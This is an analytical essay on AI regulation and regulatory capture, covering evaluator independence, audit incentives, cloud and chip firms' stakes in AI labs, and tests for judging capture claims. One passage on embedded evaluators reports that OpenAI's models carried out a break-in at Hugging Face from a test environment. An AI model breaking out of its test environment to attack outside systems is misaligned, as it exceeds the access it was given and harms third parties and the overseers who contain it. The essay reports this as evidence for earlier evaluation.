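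Frontier laws cover few companies, while rules on how AI is used cover many, so software vendors and large consulting firms should care more about laws like the EU's AI Act. Firms that specialize in testing for dangerous capabilities have more to gain from frontier laws.

### What evaluators and vendors ask for

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, a group of evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to use several evaluation organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees and let them publish with limited redactions. They also asked for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

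Some signatories lead or work for organisations that could gain from this, such as Transluce, METR, SecureBio and AIUC. Others, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are better known as academics who warn about AI's dangers. All signed in a personal capacity.

One of the letter's conditions is that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the lab. Accenture appears to fail it. The condition is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, and it would also remove a very large competitor from the market.

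Desai, who runs Schellman, would set different requirements for assessors: minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so strict accreditation would suit it. A small nonprofit that understands frontier models better than most accountants might struggle to get accredited. But Desai also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals need each other, and that assessments should stay affordable for small developers. She praises a joint offering from AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

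Evaluators have asked for a rule that would exclude some consulting firms, and an accredited assessor has asked for rules that could exclude some evaluators. Both proposals could improve audits.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created demand for certification by giving certified AI developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The state's attorney general would have approved the private bodies that certified them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, which stalled that year. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, later signed the evaluators' letter.

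Certification under SB 813 would have been optional, but the legal protection could have been worth a lot. If a certificate cost $5 million and reduced a lab's expected damages by $20 million a year, the lab would gain $15 million. Certifiers would gain the fee, and injured people might lose compensation. The lab would also have a reason to pick the approved certifier with the weakest requirements. Fathom is a nonprofit, so it is closer to a Baptist than the companies that would have sold the certificates.

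### Regulatory markets

The idea behind SB 813 resembles a proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Their alternative works like this:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
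2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
3. AI companies must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulators compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to meet the government's targets.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fail.

Private regulators would do more than auditors, because they would also design the rules and procedures that their customers follow. Companies might gain from cheaper compliance, and the public from better methods. But companies could shop around for a lenient regulator, so the proposal depends on the government noticing and punishing leniency.

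That is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose a good regulator's customers would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years on average, and a bad regulator's once in 100 years. The good one has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the bad one has a 90 per cent chance. After ten years without one, the government would have little idea which regulator was which. It would need to look at warning signs, such as failed safeguards and near misses.

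In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examined how the government should reward private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies pay best. They warned against "bounty incentives", which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies behave safely once they learn that their regulator is careful, so a careful regulator catches nothing and earns nothing. Under their "vigilant incentives", the government pays the regulator unless the regulator is found to have missed something it should have caught.

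A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose careful regulation costs an extra $2 million, and the government's reward is $10 million:

| Regulator | How its customers behave | Regulator earns from a bounty | Regulator earns from vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Safely | −$2 million | $8 million |
| Careless | Unsafely | Nothing | $10 million, or nothing if the government discovers the failure |

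The careless regulator always does better under a bounty, but the careful one does better under vigilant pay if the government has more than a 20 per cent chance of discovering a failure. Above that threshold, the careless regulator expects less than $8 million. So the government still needs enough of its own experts to check some of the work.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would have kept the competition in Clark and Hadfield's proposal but dropped an important safeguard, because it didn't require evaluators to be licensed.

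### When the audited company chooses the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to please that client. Credit ratings offer unusually clear evidence of this because the two largest agencies changed who paid them at different times. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

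The consequences were far worse in the 2000s. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by issuers can't explain the whole failure, because poor models and falling house prices also contributed.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy by randomly putting about half of 473 factories under a different system for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned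 more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, so honest reports changed what companies did. The experiment combined several reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helped.

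AI evaluators may face more pressure than Gujarat's auditors did, because they have few possible customers. The White House accord has six signatories, so an evaluator that offended one would lose a sixth of the clients the accord creates. A dishonest evaluator would also be harder to catch. A second inspector can check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

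### Remedies and who would gain from them

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the lab choose and pay the evaluator, as in Gujarat. A levy on all frontier developers could provide the money. At 0.05 per cent of revenue, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million and one with $500 million would pay $250,000, which together would more than cover two $5 million audits. If each lab bought its own audit instead, the smaller one would spend 1 per cent of its revenue and the larger one 0.01 per cent. A levy would therefore remove most of the larger lab's cost advantage, as well as the evaluator's reason to please its client.

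Random assignment would hurt firms that win work through existing relationships, such as large consultancies. It would help small evaluators good enough to qualify. But frontier evaluation needs specialised skills, so a biosecurity group shouldn't be randomly assigned to test a model for hacking abilities. The pool's managers could choose at random among qualified specialists or let the regulator decide.

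Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, wouldn't depend on labs for income, though they might depend on politicians. If auditors were banned from selling other services to the same client, the client would still pay their audit fees, but they would have less income to lose. Waiting periods before staff can move between an evaluator and a lab would address the temptation to favor a lab they hope to work for.

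None of these remedies would have given METR the right to publish the evidence Anthropic redacted. A law could let a regulator see the full report or decide which redactions were reasonable. Labs would lose some control over their secrets, but the public version of the report could stay the same.

### Paid audits can still be useful

People who can test a frontier model could also earn a lot by building one, so an audit system that paid poorly would have few good auditors. Donations and public funding only change who pays them. The auditors in Gujarat received fees under both systems, but they told the truth much more often when the factory didn't choose and pay them.

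An auditor with a commercial interest can still be right. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because dangerous behaviour can arise while a company is still developing a model or using it privately. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this. But its main example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out from a test environment, and an outsider who saw only the finished product couldn't have prevented that.

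It is less clear that labs act on what evaluators find. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86 per cent), the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, but the public often can't tell whether an evaluation made a model safer.

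The study proposes, among other remedies, formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the repairs. Evaluators would get some extra work from verification but almost none from a duty to respond, because they earn the same fee whether or not a lab acts on their report. Commercial interest therefore explains an evaluator's support for mandatory audits much better than its support for a duty to respond.

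## Firms that sit in several layers at once

A rule that hurts labs and helps clouds could leave Google better or worse off, because Google is both a lab and a cloud provider. It also designs chips, sells its closed Gemini models, releases open ones and owns a large share of Anthropic, which competes with Gemini. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are similarly hard to classify. To estimate what such a company gains from a rule, one has to add up the rule's effects on each of its businesses and investments.

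### Who owns and supplies whom

The most detailed information comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its main contracts before it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. These "Class N" shares have no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as mainly strategic business partners.

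Anthropic also buys computing power from its investors. It has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that this averages about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft over the length of each contract. The three clouds also resell Anthropic's models for a fee. Sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

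Microsoft's largest stake is in OpenAI. According to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI and put $5 billion into Anthropic in November 2025. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about 11 per cent of its total (Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

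Nvidia invests in companies that use its chips. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who called Nvidia "double exposed", since a slowdown in AI could reduce both its sales and the value of its investments. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia also agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale.

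| Company | Chips it designs | Models it develops | Stakes in labs | Labs' spending commitments to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Gemini, plus open models | 13.4% of Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic: at least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium | Nova | 14.6% of Anthropic (November 2026), plus convertible notes | Anthropic: at least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
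| Microsoft | Maia | MAI | About 27% of OpenAI (July 2026); some of Anthropic | OpenAI: $250 billion (October 2025); Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nvidia | The chips most labs and clouds use | Open models | $10 billion of Anthropic shares bought in November 2026, among others | Labs get most of its chips through cloud companies |

The clouds design their own chips, so they are Nvidia's competitors as well as its customers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, more than half of its data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer. If a rule made Nvidia's chips more expensive but didn't cover the clouds' own designs, the clouds would pay more for Nvidia's chips but find it easier to rent out their own. Google is well placed to profit because Anthropic is already a very large outside customer for its TPUs.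 Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, though some of that will go to other providers.

### Adding up the effects

The gain formula for a single business still applies to each part of the company. The stakes then need a term of their own:

**Net effect = sum of the changes in the value of each business + sum of (ownership share × change in each lab's value)**

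A yearly gain in the first term has to be converted to a present value before it can be added to a one-off change in a lab's value. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, a permanent yearly gain is worth ten times its yearly amount.

Suppose that a cloud owns 15 per cent of a lab that sells closed models. A new law makes it legally safer for banks to run open-weight models, and some of the lab's customers switch to them. The lab loses $1 billion in value, which costs the cloud $150 million. But the cloud also rents out the computers on which those banks run their new models:

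| Part of the cloud's business | Change in yearly profit | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting open-weight models | +$40 million | +$400 million |
| Reselling the lab's models and renting it computers | −$15 million | −$150 million |
| The cloud's own closed models | −$5 million | −$50 million |
| 15 per cent of the lab | | −$150 million |
| **Total** | | **+$50 million** |

A cloud provider that gains $50 million from a law that costs a lab $1 billion would break even if it owned 5 per cent of the lab, and lose money if it owned more.

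Contracts like Anthropic's would increase the cloud's gain. Suppose $10 million of the $15 million in lost yearly profit came from computers the lab no longer needed. If the lab had promised to pay for them for ten years, the cloud would keep that income, worth about $61 million today. The clouds that supply Anthropic therefore have some protection against rules that reduce its sales, as long as Anthropic can pay, but their resale fees would still fall when customers buy less.

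Analysts can easily count the same money twice when a lab trades with its owner. If the cloud raised the lab's rent by $100 million a year, the cloud's hosting business would gain $1 billion in value and the lab would lose $1 billion. The cloud would bear 15 per cent of the lab's loss, so its net gain would be $850 million.

### Which ownership share to use

Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake understates its interest in Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each. These prices are so far below $83 that the notes gain or lose almost as much as shares would. An ownership cap limits how many notes Amazon can exchange, but Amazon can waive it. If Amazon exchanged them all, it would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic.

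This difference could determine whether a cloud gains or loses from the law. In the example above, a cloud with 14.6 per cent of the lab would gain $54 million, while one with 23.6 per cent would lose $36 million. If Anthropic's share price fell 1 per cent from $83, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on its Anthropic shares and $1.3 billion on the notes.

Nvidia's recently purchased Anthropic shares matter much less to it than its sales do. A 1 per cent fall in the value of the shares would cost it $100 million, whereas a 1 per cent fall in a single quarter's revenue would cost it about $870 million in gross profit. If a rule made Anthropic less valuable but led other companies to buy more chips, Nvidia would probably gain overall.

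A supply contract can also matter more than any stake. SpaceX's AI business sells Grok models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic. The rent would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contract's yearly value at 63 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A government order that kept Claude off the market for months might win Grok some customers, but SpaceX could lose far more if Anthropic then cancelled the contract.

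### Why did Anthropic's investors sign the open-weights letter?

Microsoft was one of the first 25 signatories of the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models, and Amazon and Google signed later. All three had invested in Anthropic, which refused to sign. Microsoft also owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, which had not signed at first either. If companies simply protected the labs they had invested in, Microsoft should have been among the last to sign.

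Hosting income is one possible reason, as in the example. Microsoft said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that 5,000 customers had used open-source models on its platform. That shows some demand, but not how much those customers spent or whether they would otherwise have bought a closed model from Microsoft.

Microsoft may also want to depend less on any single lab. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, explains Microsoft's signing of the letter as a hedge against being tied to one closed supplier. Microsoft's work on its own models fits that explanation, since it intends them to come close to the leading models' abilities within three to six months of those models' release, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. But Microsoft could be building its own models to save money and have signed the letter for another reason.

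The investors may have thought the letter would hardly affect Anthropic. Suppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, and the letter made a ban 1 percentage point less likely. The letter would then have cost Anthropic $100 million on average, and an investor with a 15 per cent stake only $15 million. Even a small gain in hosting or goodwill would have outweighed the investor's loss.

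Or they may have agreed with the letter's argument about defenders, since they have large computer networks of their own to protect.

All of these explanations predict the same signature, so the signature can't show which is right. Knowing Microsoft's profit margins on open and closed models would help, as would knowing what it privately asked officials for. The episode does show that a company can hold a large stake in a closed lab without taking the lab's position. Likewise, Anthropic relied on three of the signatories for computing power and much of its sales, but it did not sign.

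Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to the letter by asking when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, and when Microsoft would open Windows and Office. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that developers replied with lists of projects the two companies had already opened. Still, free models help Nvidia sell chips, whereas opening CUDA might make it easier for customers to switch to another company's chips.

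Nvidia's interest in open models goes beyond chip sales. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing them, and by mid-November it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts them.

### Where the method fails

The managers who sell Claude on Google's cloud and those who sell Gemini may want different laws, and each group can lobby through its own contacts and trade associations. Netting leaves out such disagreements because it treats a company as if it made every decision to maximize its total value. A company's public position may instead reflect whichever group has more influence, and Google's silence on the GAIN AI Act could have come from a disagreement like this.

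Companies can also misjudge the consequences of their actions, as Amazon may have done when its chief executive told officials about the flaw in Fable 5. An analyst calculating the effects afterwards would conclude that Amazon acted against its own interests.

Stakes also change quickly, sometimes because of the same events that a rule would affect. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more in financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. A rule that delayed new data centres could therefore delay both Amazon's next investment and its rental income. An estimate based on Microsoft's holdings in October 2025 would have left out Anthropic, because Microsoft invested in it the following month.

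The largest obstacle is missing information. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders have to piece together its contracts from what its suppliers disclose. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) points out that Microsoft doesn't reveal its profit on the $24.1 billion it received from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Without that figure, outsiders can't fill in the first term of the formula.

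Even Anthropic's filing has large gaps. Anthropic blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets it must meet to get Google's money, and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Alphabet, Google's parent, called its customer "a private company".

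Companies may disagree about what an investment is worth. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. A rule that reduced their value by 1 per cent would cost Amazon $1.5 billion by its own valuation and $1.3 billion by Anthropic's.

Anthropic's share price should make one part of the calculation easier. Once the shares have traded for several months, researchers can use an event study to estimate how much an unexpected rule changes Anthropic's value, then multiply that change by the fraction of the company each investor owns.

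## Judge a claim of regulatory capture

If a future share-price study showed that a safety law made Anthropic more valuable, that would be good evidence that Anthropic gained, but it wouldn't show regulatory capture, because almost any rule makes somebody richer. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". They trace the problem to Stigler, who thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. By that reasoning, any company that profits from a safety law was probably behind it.

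### Four things to show

A critic who says that a company wants a law to protect its own position should be able to show that:

1. a named company gains from a named provision, in a way the critic can explain;
2. the company asked for that provision;
3. the provision survived into the final rule, at least partly because of the company's efforts;
4. the public is worse off because of it.

Carpenter and Moss set similar standards, but they also require that the company knowingly pushed the rule away from the public interest. By their definition, a lab that sincerely expected its favourite rule to prevent a catastrophe couldn't be responsible for capture, even if it was wrong and earned a lot from the rule. The list above requires only that the company asked for the rule, because outsiders can sometimes find requests, but companies seldom leave a record of what they believed.

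The American scrubber standard of 1979 comes close to meeting all four conditions. The Congressional Budget Office's projections imply that in 2000 it would cost over $3 billion a year more than emissions trading, for the same total emissions. A critic claiming capture would still need letters or drafts showing that the high-sulfur coal producers it protected asked for the scrubber requirement.

Public loss is usually the hardest part to show, because people disagree about what a rule should achieve. Carpenter and Moss ask critics to state a view of the public interest that evidence could contradict. For an AI transparency law, a critic might predict that fewer companies will train frontier models but serious incidents will remain just as common. A company's profit doesn't prove public loss, because in Laufer and colleagues' two-company model, some rules make the product safer and both companies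 richer.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a testing law would bring the public a net benefit of $500 million a year, but a lab's amendment reduces this to $300 million. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no law. If the amendment instead turned the benefit into a net loss of $100 million, they would call it strong capture, and the public would do better if legislators repealed or replaced the law. Critics who call for repeal just because a company influenced a law are assuming strong capture.

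### Sacks and Vance

The accusation is older than the American laws on frontier AI. In 2023, critics of President Biden's executive order on AI argued that regulation would benefit only the biggest companies. Platformer replied in *The case for a little AI regulation* that not every safety rule is regulatory capture.

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, when he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The strongest form of the argument is that dozens of legislatures can pass dozens of different laws, which a company with a large legal department can handle much better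 than a start-up can.

But the state laws on frontier developers do not apply to most start-ups, so Anthropic gains almost nothing from California's, which it endorsed. Start-ups have more to fear from laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's, and blaming Anthropic for those would require separate evidence.

Sacks has a better case against the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. The bill's lower computing threshold would eventually cover many smaller developers, and Anthropic wrote the draft, so it clearly asked for the provision. But no version of the bill has become law.

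His charge that closed labs want to use safety rules against open-weight models makes an even stronger case that they would gain. As Axios summarised the argument, such rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. There is also some evidence that labs asked for such rules, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied against Chinese rivals, though Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban. But this isn't capture, because the lobbying failed and the White House framework left open models alone after their release.

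At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent (Kowatek, *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). That is worth asking, although the regulation may benefit both. Governments should ask the same when a massive incumbent wants less regulation, as Nvidia did when it lobbied for looser export controls.

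### R Street and Metcalf

The R Street Institute makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. It points out that five or six companies have taken turns leading in generative AI, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. This competition gives companies a reason to want rules that slow their rivals. They also know more about AI than legislators do, and the largest have already paid to build lobbying operations. People who might start a competing company have no lobbyists, though investors such as Andreessen Horowitz may speak for them.

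The rest of R Street's argument establishes a motive and an opportunity for "incumbents", which it says include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their motives look much less uniform when the companies are separated by business. Google and Meta fought SB 1047, while Microsoft and Amazon earn money from hosting other companies' models, including open ones. R Street doesn't name a provision that any of them asked for and got. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of reasoning to convicting a son of murder because he had quarrelled with his father.

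R Street prefers to leave much of AI governance to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters. That could also benefit incumbents, especially if they could choose who checked them.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, he gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

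These are good reasons for caution, but they apply more to some businesses than others. A frontier lab knows things about its models that officials can't easily check, whereas a bank using a chatbot may understand it little better than its regulator does. Superior knowledge is also less of an advantage when well-informed companies disagree. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, can each tell Congress what the other leaves out about chip exports. These reasons for caution don't show that a company has captured any particular rule, so Metcalf's paper is better read as a warning than as a finding of capture.

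### What policy experts see

Much of companies' influence on policy is private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who were likely to have seen it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff at think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen interviews were with people from the US side of the debate and four with people from EU or UK organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

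| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics | Paying for research or supplying computing power | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Presenting the engineers who build AI as the only real experts | 7 |
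| Influence on the media | Promoting the industry's view through news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, because the leading labs now have large businesses to protect. The other said that such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

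The former congressional staffer gave some support to the entrenchment theory. In the staffer's view, large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

Most of the experts didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might also have disagreed about what would count as a public loss. The interviews can't show how common each channel is, because the sample was small and the interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels. The interviews also took place before any of the current frontier laws were in force.

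### Capture through weak rules

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. The idea is older than Stigler's theory. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, but that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

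A weak AI law or voluntary safety work could help labs in the same way if it made a stronger law seem unnecessary. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can influence what regulators focus on through evaluations and alignment techniques (methods meant to make models behave as intended).

OpenAI's lobbying to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act fits the four conditions better than the usual accusations do. OpenAI asked for this in writing, and lawmakers granted it in the final act. But other companies wanted much the same, and lawmakers had their own reason to agree, since many customers use these models for harmless tasks. It is also unclear whether the public lost, because the act set separate safety requirements for the most capable models.

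| Claim | Does the company gain? | Did it ask? | Did the provision survive? | Did the public lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic used SB 53 to burden start-ups | Hardly | It endorsed the law, which spares most start-ups | Yes, with those exemptions | No good evidence |
| Closed labs used safety rules to stop open-weight rivals | They would | Reportedly, against Chinese rivals | No | No such rule exists |
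| Microsoft and Amazon used the GAIN AI Act to get chips first | They would | They supported the bill | No, though a later rule protects American supply | Unclear |
| OpenAI weakened the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes, but others wanted it too | Disputed |

### Newer studies

If companies mislead regulators by supplying most of the technical information, their public comments are one place to look for evidence. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information related to AI. Removing duplicates and very short submissions left 2,664.

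Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, relative to the length of their comments. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in their comments alone. But it counted citations and did not measure how officials responded, and companies may prefer to raise important points in private meetings.

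*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. Companies' most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. This is an argument for weaker rules, so it fits what the experts had feared two years earlier.

The count is weak evidence of how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that experts had compiled on the subject. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and had none in common for 35, though they later discussed their differences. The list of mechanisms also includes disregarding existing laws, but a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't changed that law, however much harm it does.

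Birhane and colleagues group Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as "Big AI". This suits a study of how powerful technology companies behave, but it hides the cases in which one of them lobbies against another.

### Three ways to misread lobbying

Counting all industry lobbyists together can make companies with opposing aims look like a single campaign. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. A similar count for the GAIN AI Act would have put Nvidia's lobbyists together with those of Microsoft and Amazon, who wanted the opposite result. The 85 per cent figure does show that other groups are badly outnumbered, which matters most when companies agree.

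A firm's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule benefits it, because the firm may be trying to avoid something worse. R Street itself accepts that some companies seek regulation for this reason. OpenAI's request that Massachusetts copy Illinois is an example. At the costs assumed earlier ($5 million a year for an audit and $20 million for the Massachusetts Senate's full package), the Illinois model would cost OpenAI $15 million less than the Senate's bill but $5 million more than no law.

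Opposing a rule doesn't prove that a firm won't gain from it either. American textile companies once wanted changes to federal limits on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi wrote that the large companies had stopped asking for changes once they complied, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that the companies may have stopped for other reasons, such as the difficulty of changing any American rule. But if Viscusi was right, the companies came to profit from a rule they had complained about. A lab could change its mind in the same way once it has paid for a testing programme.

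### When it makes sense to speak of one industry

Companies that disagree about chips or testing may still agree about who should regulate them. Carpenter and Moss think firms can unite more easily behind deregulation, which can lower costs for all of them, than behind a barrier to entry that helps some and hurts others. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

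Liability and copyright are possible examples. In Colorado, a software trade group and the state's Chamber of Commerce both opposed making developers and deployers jointly liable. Most labs would also like cheap and legally safe access to training data, whatever they think of safety tests.

Preemption is a good issue on which to test the idea, since both Leading the Future and Anthropic, which funded the rival network, have asked for some of it. The preemption in the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have affected each kind of business differently:

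| Business | Likely effect of the June draft's preemption |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | A gain, from having one main set of duties and no new state laws on development |
| Open-weight developers | A gain, especially if states were considering shutdown duties |
| Chipmakers and clouds | Little direct effect, though their customers might spend more |
| Downstream deployers | Little effect from suspending rules on how developers build models |
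| Assurance firms | A loss, unless federal law required as much outside testing |

"The industry wants preemption" fairly describes many model developers and their investors, but not the whole AI industry. Even developers would not all gain equally. Overriding three similar transparency laws would save a large lab very little, so most of the benefit would come from preventing stricter laws, such as the Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed.

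The companies have not won despite their shared interest, since the three main bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Birhane and colleagues describe President Trump's 2025 executive order against state AI laws as a ban, but California's law took effect anyway.

If Congress passed broad preemption, the public's loss would depend on what replaced the state laws. A strong federal law might protect people better than three weaker state ones, though states would still lose the power to respond to new dangers. Officials would also find the companies' arguments harder to judge than those on chip exports, where Nvidia and Anthropic have reason to correct each other. They would need advice from people outside the companies, but concern about industry's influence on academics came up in ten of the 17 interviews.
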